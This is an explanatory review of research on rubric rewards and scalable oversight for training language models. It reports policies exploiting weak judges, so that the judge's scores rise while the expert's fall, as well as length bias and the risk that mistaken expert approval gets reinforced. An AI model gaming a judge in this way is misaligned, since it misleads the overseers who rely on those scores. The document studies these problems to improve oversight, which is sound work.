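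If the criteria contain the expertise, the judge should need less of its own, and the results mostly support this. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, it scored 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% without. The benefit varied between judges, and was only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Gunjal and colleagues also gave judges about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a physician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. Rubrics helped judges of every size choose the approved answer more often, and small judges improved most.

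The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data, including expert-written data, to AI developers. Their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial suits the company's business. The business benefits less from their finding that a model can write rubrics as useful as a physician's, although the method still needs a source of reference answers.

### A thousand prompts from another data company

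Mehta and his three co-authors work at Surge AI, which also sells expert data. They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on about 900 of the 1,000 prompts in their ComplexConstraints training set, mostly business writing, scheduling and other office work. Each prompt came with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A related model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

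The improvement carried over to AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following that Meta built with different rubric writers, where the share of tasks passed rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Mehta and colleagues report a single training run and have no matching run with model-written rubrics, so their results show that expert rubrics work but not that experts have to write them.

A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 AdvancedIF prompts with expert-written criteria. After training, 30 of the model's 81 answers to other prompts met every criterion, up from 21 before, and the answers were a third shorter.

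The best frontier model may already meet nearly all the criteria that experts write, even if it often misses at least one on a given task. On Surge's public benchmark of 75 prompts, the best frontier model on 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. That score exaggerates how much models still have to learn from rubrics, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. The tasks have about 21 criteria each on average, and a model that met each one with a probability of 95.7%, independently of the others, would meet all 21 only about 40% of the time.

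Expert rubrics appeal for similar reasons to firms that use them but don't sell data. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and combined them with an automatic measure of the search results. Compared with all-or-nothing rewards, this raised the rate at which the right passage appeared in the top three results by up to 6%. The four criteria are the same for every query, so the experiment doesn't test per-item rubrics, but the appeal is much the same because a small amount of expert time can guide a lot of training.

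### Passing on knowledge and drawing it out

The best reply to the sceptics is that although the reward covers only what the experts wrote, the model can learn more than that. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text before this kind of training begins, and they don't always use what they learned from it.

In the deposit case, the policy may be able to explain the registration rule when asked but rarely mention it otherwise. Suppose that rubrics for hundreds of other legal prompts reward answers that check whether a landlord, employer or seller followed the required procedure. Training on them may teach the policy to check routinely, so that it raises the missing registration even though no criterion mentions it. The rubrics would then have drawn out knowledge already in the policy instead of passing on the lawyer's.

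The way the training works makes this more plausible. The policy never reads the rubric, so training can reinforce a fact only if it turns up in one of the policy's own answers. A rubric therefore passes knowledge on by selecting among answers the policy already gives. If half the answers give two years and half give three, the scores favor the one the lawyer believes. Drawing out also works by selection, but it selects things the policy would have got right if asked directly.

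Some of the ComplexConstraints results seem to show training drawing out abilities the model already had. Every training prompt was a single message, yet the biggest gains came on the long conversations in the MultiChallenge test, where the score for retaining earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Criteria for a business letter or a meeting schedule contain no facts about those conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model got better at keeping track of many requirements at once. They also note that the result echoes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its initial training and needs only a few good examples to learn how to use it.

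Another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments comes closer to isolating the effect, by having models of different sizes write rubrics without reference answers. The trained policy scored 31.9% on HealthBench with rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model of the policy's own size, 32.4% with o3-mini's and 34.2% with GPT-4o's. A model that knows about as much as the policy can't have passed on much knowledge, yet training on Qwen's rubrics gave a score 8 points higher than training on ratings alone. However, the judge was a stronger model, and the rubrics may have helped it apply its own knowledge.

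*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses the reverse setup. The policy graded its own answers, so no stronger judge could add knowledge, and it still improved on HealthBench. But physicians wrote its rubrics, so each experiment removes only one of the two outside sources of knowledge.

Even if drawing out is common, it answers only part of the sceptical argument. It can help with merits that the rubric doesn't mention, but not with mistaken criteria. If a policy could already state the three-year limit, a mistaken criterion would train it not to. The reward also doesn't protect the unmentioned merits, which can get worse as training improves the ones the rubric covers.

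### An experiment that could separate the two

To tell whether rubrics teach a model something new or draw out what it already knows, researchers need to find out what the model knew before training. *RuACT* comes nearest to doing this. It sampled eight answers to each medical prompt from Qwen3-4B before training and picked out the criteria that none of the eight met. Another 64 attempts produced an answer that met the criterion in only 21% of these cases. In 100 of the cases, adding the criterion itself to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. *RuACT* concludes that the model could already meet these criteria but rarely did so unprompted.

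The jump to 91% shows that the model can follow the criteria, but it isn't strong evidence that they draw out what the model already knew, because stating a criterion also gives away its content. A model that has never connected a symptom with a heart scan can still recommend the scan when prompted to, and a criterion such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" contains the whole answer.

*RuACT* also tracked 931 such criteria through ordinary rubric training. After training, at least one of eight new answers met the criterion in 35.02% of cases. Luck explains some of this, because the untrained model would also have met a few of the criteria on a second try. But even 32 tries had succeeded for only 17% of them in the earlier test, so training probably accounts for more than half of the 35%. However, all 931 criteria counted towards the reward, so the policy could have learned them either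 way.

A cleaner experiment would start by questioning the policy about the fact behind each criterion without revealing it. "How long does a tenant have to sue?" does this, while "mention the three-year limit" doesn't. The researchers would then remove a random third of the criteria from the reward for the whole of training. At the end, experts would mark the policy's answers against the complete rubrics. The two accounts predict different results:

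| Type of criterion | If rubrics only pass knowledge on | If training also draws knowledge out |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the reward | Improves | Improves |
| Removed, and the policy knew the fact | Stays the same | Improves |
| Removed, and the policy didn't know the fact | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The removed criteria must not overlap with the remaining ones, or scores on them would improve by association. The researchers could also add false criteria where the policy is already correct, to measure how easily training overrides correct knowledge. If better experts wrote the removed criteria than wrote the rest, the experiment would be a form of sandwiching, testing whether a policy can learn to do things its supervisors wouldn't have thought to ask for.

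Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does part of it, leaving out criteria at random during training and then scoring the policy on the complete rubric. Dropping between 30% and 50% of the criteria usually worked best, and the policies did better on prompts unlike those in training. But the dropped criteria change during training, so every criterion is part of the reward at some point. Leaving out the same criteria throughout training would provide the missing comparison.

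## The view that saving expert time is itself a form of scalable oversight

Even if rubrics can't make a model better than the experts who wrote them, they let a few experts supervise a very large number of answers. Some researchers think this is itself a form of scalable oversight, and may be the more important one.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the main argument for this view in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem* (2024). He considers the central case to be an ordinary one, in which AIs take a great many actions and people could eventually understand any one of them but don't have time to study them all. Oversight research then aims to get better supervision from the same amount of human time, or equally good supervision from less. Shlegeris notes that people usually explain scalable oversight with a different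 case, in which an extremely powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human can understand, and he agrees that this case matters too.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 expert hours to review a million actions, or 36 seconds per action. The experts will almost always miss a flaw that any of them could find in two hours. Spending all 10,000 hours on a single action might reveal much subtler flaws, but would leave the other 999,999 actions unreviewed.

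Shlegeris thinks much of the risk from AI comes from the first systems powerful enough to transform society, which he doesn't expect to be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could do something dangerous that the project couldn't uncover even by spending its whole budget. He thinks it much more likely that people would miss the danger with the kind of check they can afford to make every time. He concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where no realistic budget would be enough.

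A reader of the post asked what it means to understand an action, since a left turn in a maze is hard to understand without knowing the whole route. The reply gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug and submits its code for review. The reviewer needs to judge how good the change is and whether it introduces a vulnerability, but she doesn't need to know the best possible fix. So the argument depends on experts recognising good work, but to write a rubric they must also describe it beforehand.

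Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. It may produce too few judgements for the money, or produce them too late to be useful. A rubric helps with both, because the expert finishes her part before the model writes its first answer. The delay returns if she has to revise the rubric during training.

### An old phrase with two meanings

The dispute is partly about what "scalable oversight" means. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential use of the phrase, treats it as making good use of limited oversight. It suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. Having experts write rubrics and a model grade with them is a similar arrangement.

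Later authors, including Bowman and colleagues, put more weight on difficulty. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes difficulty part of the definition, so a task people can evaluate well doesn't need scalable oversight. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) holds that once AI reaches general intelligence, the issue becomes safety instead of human effort.

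Other authors use "scalable oversight" in both senses. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what AI systems do. *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?* (2025) compares several definitions and concludes that they all concern cases where people's ability to grade an AI is "limited in quantity or quality".

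A rubric that saves expert time contributes to scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, but in Bowman and colleagues' sense it also has to work on a model that outperforms the experts. Under either definition, experiments are needed to determine how much supervision an hour of expert time can provide.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) took up Shlegeris's framing, pricing accurate labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at 10 cents. They then trained language models on simple classification tasks. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. With at least $256 but less than $1,024, it was best to buy a mixture and train the model on the cheap labels first. With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only accurate labels.

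If the same pattern holds for open-ended writing, a cheap rubric judge is most useful to people who can't afford many expert grades. That is far from certain, because the thresholds depend on the prices and the tasks. A commenter on Mallen and Belrose's summary of their work asked for tests on harder tasks and, eventually, with human labellers.

### Training on stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tested the idea on tasks much closer to the ones people use rubrics for. They did the work at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, and they cite Shlegeris's post when they explain why they focus on volume.

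In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. It trained on 500 topics, and the researchers tested it on 150 others. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the expert. It critiqued a story in detail, then scored the story out of 100.

In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Given a research proposal, it had to describe the best first experiment in enough detail for someone to carry it out in about a week. The training set had around 300 proposals and the test set had 60, all from earlier participants in two research programmes. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert.

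The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took about 100,000 graded answers. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, and they used these gains as the upper limit for comparison. Then they replaced the expert with a weak judge, another copy of the model they were training, and gave it the expert's grading instructions. Training with this judge achieved only 8% of the expert-trained gain for stories, or about 3 points, but 39% for research plans, or about 7 points.

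In both cases, the expert's score rose, then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the weak judge's score kept going up. The researchers therefore looked for ways to bring the weak judge closer to the expert without asking the expert to grade everything.

Their rubric method for stories worked as follows:

1. The strong model reads ten stories, with the expert's and the weak judge's critiques of each, and writes a rubric that should bring the weak judge closer to the expert. It does this 20 times.
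2. The weak judge tries each rubric on 800 stories that the expert has scored. The researchers keep the three rubrics that agree best with the expert and combine their scores.
3. The policy trains on the combined score for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new stories. If the average hasn't fallen significantly, training continues. If it has, the researchers collect new critiques and go back to the first step.

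The regular checks are necessary because the researchers found it hard to undo the damage once the policy had learned to exploit the judge. They also take a lot of expert time. Each rubric needs only ten expert critiques, but most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and deciding when to stop.

To compare a rubric with the expert, Ye and Benton calculate how closely the two sets of advantages agree:

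ρ = average over prompts of [ E(A_exp · A_pr) / (σ(A_exp) · σ(A_pr)) ]

A_exp is an answer's advantage under the expert's scores, and A_pr is its advantage under the weak judge's scores. E is the average over answers to the same prompt, and σ is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Agreement matters because training raises the probability of an answer roughly in proportion to A_pr. After a small training step of size η, the expected change in the expert's average score is:

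change ≈ η · E(R_exp · A_pr)

where R_exp is the expert's score. Suppose the expert gives four stories 80, 60, 70 and 50, and the judge gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The average product is (80 + 60 − 70 − 50)/4 = 5, so training should improve the stories even though the judge has put the second and third in the wrong order.

The real results were worse than the formula predicted. It usually predicted improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton think the formula may not predict sudden failures, such as stories that become incoherent or far too long. Measuring ρ accurately also takes around a thousand expert grades, so even checking whether a judge is any good uses a lot of expert time.

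### Rubrics compared with examples and trained judges

The table gives the share of the gap that each method closed, along with how much expert grading it needed compared with direct training on the expert's scores:

| How the weak judge got its guidance | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics shared by all prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
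| A separate rubric for each prompt | Minimal gain | No gain |
| Separate examples for each prompt | About 35%, with some 5,000 grades | No gain |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques, smaller versions | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques, largest version | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Shared rubrics helped with stories, but for research plans they did no better than the expert's plain instructions. Rewriting the rubrics added little after the first round in either task. For stories, nearly every answer soon scored high under the new rubrics. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has adapted to a judge, changing the judge's instructions doesn't correct its judgement enough.

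They also tried showing the judge five complete gradings by the expert instead of a rubric. With some sets of examples, the judge agreed well with the expert at first, but the policy learned to exploit the examples faster than it exploited rubrics. Choosing stories on which the weak judge was least consistent, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, led to no better agreement than picking stories at random.

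The results for separate rubrics are the most discouraging for the per-item approach, and they seem to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that specific criteria beat generic ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A rubric author can list the facts that a good answer to a medical question should include. A story prompt, though, is only a topic of one to five words, and criticism of one story about a lighthouse may not apply to the next. Ye and Benton also based each prompt's rubric on only two, four or six graded answers, and they didn't search for the best rubric or check when to stop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about careful rubrics by human experts.

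Fine-tuning the judge worked much better than giving it a rubric. The researchers trained it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it every few hundred steps with critiques of the policy's latest answers. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 in each round. Fine-tuning required many critiques because training on a small number made the judge agree with the expert less than before.

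The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. Judges that learned from the critiques alone did as well as judges that also saw the scores. A judge that learned only to predict scores was much easier to exploit, and the expert's rating of the policy began to fall within 200 steps in every round. That judge also had to score without first writing a critique, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training without the critiques. The result still fits an earlier finding in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), which used feedback in words to match a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

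In another test, the researchers retrained the policy from scratch with judges from different rounds. A judge that had seen critiques of only the untrained model's stories couldn't close the whole gap, but judges from the next two rounds could. This suggests a risk in writing all the rubrics before training, because the rubric writers can't respond to the new kinds of answers that training produces.

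### How much expert time the methods saved

The "50 times fewer" figure overstates the saving because it compares the expert grades needed to close 35% of the gap with those direct training on expert scores would need to close all of it. The shared-rubric run on stories used about 3,000 expert grades, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. If direct training had improved the policy at a constant rate, it would have closed 35% of the gap after 52,500 grades, and the real saving would be about seventeenfold. If most of the improvement came early, the saving would be smaller still.

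Only the methods that closed the whole gap can be compared directly, and they needed a third as many expert grades for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. These smaller savings would still matter to a team with few experts. If a human took 20 minutes to write each critique, a threefold reduction from 150,000 stories would save the team more than 30,000 hours.

Shared rubrics used the fewest expert grades of the methods that helped with stories, but fine-tuning achieved more with more grades. The smallest fine-tuned version used 7,500 grades, a twentyfold saving on 150,000. That was about two and a half times as many as the rubrics used, and it closed more than twice as much of the gap. Spending the extra grades on rubrics would probably have achieved little, since later rounds of rewriting hardly helped.

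The count also leaves out the time spent writing rubrics. A language model can write 20 candidates in minutes, but a human expert might need days. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise used a frontier model to write their rubrics for code, so neither study measures how long human experts take to write rubrics.

Ye and Benton acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and two pairs of models, with one or two runs of each method. Runs with identical data could turn out quite differently. Their results suggest that more intelligent models might benefit less from explicit grading guidance, since Haiku 4.5 already judged research plans fairly well without it. But because each pair had a different task, they couldn't separate the effect of intelligence from that of the task.

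In the experiment, the expert was always far stronger than the policy, so the results provide no direct evidence about supervision when the policy knows more than the expert.

### When more hours don't help

Saving expert time is of little use if experts couldn't identify the better answer however long they had. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes mistakes that people make because they lack time or attention from those they would make even with perfect information and a long time to think. Saving expert time addresses only the first kind.

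The lawyer could have found the new three-year limit with another hour of reading, but even another month wouldn't have corrected the physicians' shared belief in drug A.

Averaging more grades also doesn't remove a bias they share. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for a single story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging 16 independent gradings would reduce that random variation to about 1 point. But if the expert always rated confident-sounding plans 10 points too high, the average would also be 10 points too high, and training on it would teach the policy to sound confident.

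Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that alignment research contains many tasks of this kind. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. As a historical example, they cite the belief, widespread among nineteenth-century physicists, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. In 1880, an expert writing a rubric for an essay on light might well have given points for describing the aether, and so would most of her colleagues.

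Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval makes matters worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments can correct such mistakes. They fear this won't work for alignment, where people could wrongly judge an AI safe and deploy it before anyone discovers the error. Ye and Benton's second task is planning alignment experiments, and their method could very efficiently make a model's plans match an expert's taste, including any mistakes in that taste.

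The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. AI systems can take on harder tasks as they improve, but people's ability to reliably evaluate hard tasks doesn't improve with them.

The best reply is that saving expert time can also let experts check harder work. Suppose a team has 1,000 expert hours and needs 3,000 grades, or 20 minutes per grade. If a better method needs only 300 grades, the experts can spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on each. They can then run the code, look up the references or ask a colleague, and catch mistakes they would have missed in 20 minutes. Shlegeris similarly suggests that if larger models learn more from each reward, developers may do best to train them with far fewer and much more expensive judgements than they use today.

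Saving expert time extends oversight to answers that take hours to judge, but not to those that no amount of checking would settle. How much it helps therefore depends on whether experts with enough time would catch the dangerous mistakes. If a three-hour review would catch most of them, saving expert time may prevent more harm than a theory of how to supervise superhuman systems. But if experts share the mistakes, a longer review will mostly make them more confident.

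The two concerns are compatible, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, has supported both. He replied to Shlegeris's post with "+1 to the quantitative story" and pointed to work on the cases that the quantitative account doesn't cover.

Irving's reply fits a distinction also found in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). The essay recommends handing safety work to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because less capable systems are easier to oversee. This agrees with Shlegeris's view that checking that takes little expert time will matter a great deal for early powerful systems. But under the essay's plan, those AIs would also do open-ended conceptual work whose results people can't check effectively, and expert grades that take less time to produce wouldn't be enough to supervise that work.

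## Whether a rubric can still rank answers at the top of the scale

Early in training, a rubric can easily separate answers because they differ in obvious ways, such as whether they urge emergency care. Later, nearly every answer gets the obvious things right, and the reward has to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Training on the rubric can keep improving the model, as the optimists expect, only if the rubric still ranks the best answers correctly. Otherwise, the model stops improving at about the level where its answers tie, however long the training runs.

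### Why mistakes about the best answers cost the most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out mathematically which errors in a reward do the most harm. They start from the usual goal of training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. A number β sets how much the distance counts, so a small β means that training chases the reward hard. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer this probability:

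new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's reward, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the starting model's answers have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the top tenth of these answers get about 15% of the probability. With β = 0.1 they get 63%, and with β = 0.02 over 99%. A strongly optimized model therefore gives almost only answers with rewards near the top of the scale, so its real quality depends on which answers get those rewards.

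The paper's main theorem makes this exact:

average true quality = ∫₀¹ q(u)·e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u. The exponential makes an error near u = 1 count far more than an equal error near u = 0. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the best answers, the model did well at first and then got much worse as it moved further from its starting point. When they ranked only the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, it soon came close to the best possible result.

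The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly over the starting model's answers, that the rewards have the same spread, and that equally good answers always get equal rewards. The first assumption is easy to accept, because we can define quality as an answer's rank among everything the starting model would write. But then a quality of 0.95 means only that an answer is better than 95% of the others, not how much better. The third assumption is harder to accept, because a judge that favours long answers constantly gives different rewards to equally good answers.

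A rubric that gives many answers full marks violates the assumption about the spread of rewards, but the formula for the new probabilities still holds. Under that formula, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before training, so training no longer favours the better answers among them.

### An example with a blind spot

The same effect appears when a model writes n answers and the reward is used to pick one. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward ranks answers below 0.9 perfectly but those above 0.9 at random.

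If the quality of each of 16 answers is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one is above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.815. A reward that can't rank answers above 0.9 then selects one of them at random, with an average quality of 0.95. Otherwise it selects the best of 16 answers below 0.9, which averages 0.9 × 16/17 ≈ 0.847. The selected answer therefore averages 0.815 × 0.95 + 0.185 × 0.847 ≈ 0.931. A perfect reward would average 16/17, or about 0.941, so being unable to rank the top answers lowers average quality by only about 0.01.

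| Answers to choose from | Perfect reward | Random above 0.9 | Reversed above 0.9 | Random below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.623 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.996 |

With 256 answers, the blind spot at the top holds the average at 0.950 while a perfect reward gets 0.996. Searching through more answers no longer helps, because the reward can't recognise the better ones when they turn up. A reward that knows nothing about the lower nine tenths has the opposite problem. It is poor with 4 answers and nearly perfect with 64. (If the top is in reverse order, more searching makes the result worse, which is a matter of rewarding the wrong thing.)

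So a rubric can work well for much of training and still be useless for the last part. Whether real rubrics fail to rank the best answers, and at what level of quality they start to fail, are empirical questions.

### Lawyers grading with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether experts order answers better with a rubric or by direct comparison. Its 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or drafting questions for a client interview, came from a private collection built by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, and was told to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and judgement. Each of 51 practising lawyers scored the answers to some tasks with Harvey's expert-written rubric, and for other tasks compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one.

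For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements into one ranking from comparisons and another from rubric scores, then checked each against the intended order. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

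The gap is much smaller for a single judgement. Lawyers who compared two versions chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and that version got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Pooling judgements widens the gap. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if each comparison is independently right with probability 0.669, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only 64% if the probability is 0.542. In rubric training the judge usually marks each answer only once, so the figures for single judgements are probably the better guide to how useful a reward would be.

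The lawyers' scores on these rubrics ranged over the whole scale instead of bunching at the top, so there was still room for better answers to score higher. But when the researchers compared versions from different levels on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Harvey's criteria probably missed much of what the instructions varied, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

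Length is a more serious complication, because the higher-level version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the compared pairs. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker version with a new one that was longer than the excellent version. The lawyers chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent version would win 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two figures. That is 7 points above chance instead of 20.3, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The lawyers may have rewarded padding, or the longer documents may have covered more of what a client needs. The follow-up tested only the pairwise choices, so it doesn't show how much length affected the rubric scores.

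Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognise merits, such as persuasive force, that they can't list in advance, which would support the sceptics. But people may simply find it easier to compare two documents than to score one. The advantage of comparing was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who ought to have the most unspoken knowledge, and this somewhat favours the simpler explanation.

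Using comparisons as a reward would also take more work than using a rubric. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while a rubric takes 16 gradings, and experts would have to keep comparing new answers as training went on. The usual solution is to train a reward model on a sample of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tried this on medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answers. The resulting policy scored 30.4% on HealthBench, about the same as one trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompts alone (30.0%). A policy trained on their best rubrics scored 35.1%.

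A judge can also use a rubric while comparing answers with each other. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites work on US exams in which this method did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

### Criteria that no longer separate the answers

A criterion is saturated when nearly all of a policy's answers meet it, and out of reach when none do. In the medical training run that *RuACT* measured, three quarters of the groups of answers had at least one criterion of each kind. The share of groups with at least one saturated criterion rose from 88.75% early in training to 91.48% at the end, while the share with at least one out of reach stayed near 84%.

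Criteria that are out of reach and criteria that are saturated both leave the training algorithm with little or nothing to compare, but they are very different evidence in this dispute. A criterion out of reach means that the rubric's author still wants something the policy doesn't do. A saturated criterion usually means that training has succeeded on that point, and it will start to separate answers again if the policy gets worse. The rubric as a whole is exhausted only when most of its criteria are saturated. The policy in *RuACT* was a small model that still had plenty to learn from its rubrics, so those figures can't show how a frontier model would do.

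In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that many important criteria in their training runs were already saturated or out of reach. The criteria that did separate answers weren't necessarily the ones people had weighted most heavily. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight during training towards criteria on which the current answers differ, but keeps the human weights for the final evaluation. It beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

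That is a good reason to use POW3R. It gets more out of criteria that still distinguish between answers, but it can't make a criterion that every answer meets useful for ranking them. *RuACT* tested a simplified version of the idea on two small models. Average scores over four benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 45.3% for the smaller model and from 56.5% to 57.3% for the larger.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use another source of information, which is the pattern of criteria an answer meets. They borrow a model from the design of exams. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The chance that an answer of quality z meets the criterion is then:

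P(met) = Φ(a·(z − b))

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of z that best fits all of an answer's marks, pulled slightly towards the average. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards, which might have separated the chest-pain answers that tied at 9/14.

Training a small Qwen model this way raised the share of criteria it met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary training, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hard criteria in two of the datasets. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, which is wrong when criteria conflict, for example when one requires completeness and another brevity. It also gives identical rewards to answers with identical marks, so someone has to add a criterion to distinguish between two answers that already meet them all.

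### Where finer criteria come from

Zhang and colleagues add criteria to a rubric by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt, which they use to score a pool of answers. GPT-4.1 then looks for differences between the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to capture those differences. They repeat this with the new rubric, so each round focuses on the best answers found so far.

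In one of their examples, a girl has chills, double vision and a history of pain at the inner corner of her eye. Two answers diagnose a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eye, and both score 18/20. Only one calls for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for the scan. It also adds a point for naming other nerves that the clot might affect. The scores become 25/27 and 22/27.

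A physician might well agree with this. But the losing answer explains how an infection near the tear duct could have spread through the veins, a merit that earns it no extra credit. GPT-4.1's instructions don't specify which answer is better, so the result depends on how it weighs the differences between the answers.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on the various rubrics. This table gives the medical results. The last column shows how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers by a stronger Qwen model was better:

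| How GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics | Wins against the stronger Qwen model | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

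The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For variety, the researchers drew on 16 frontier models of 2025. Better examples clearly made better rubrics. The improvement on HealthBench matters most, because physicians wrote its criteria, whereas GPT-4.1 both refined the training rubrics and chose the winners in the head-to-head tests. (The researchers did this on purpose, so that a disagreement between two models about quality couldn't blur the results.)

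Refinement improved the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers, but they still agreed on fewer than half. Ties count as errors here, so the rubrics weren't necessarily worse than a coin toss, but many excellent answers must still have been hard to separate with them. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement was already 66.2% before any refinement.

The ability to tell excellent answers from very good ones came from outside the policy, because frontier models wrote the examples and GPT-4.1 judged what set them apart. A laboratory training the world's strongest model couldn't arrange this so easily. Zhang and colleagues mention that letting a model think for longer or rewrite its work can also produce strong examples, but someone would still have to see why those answers were better.

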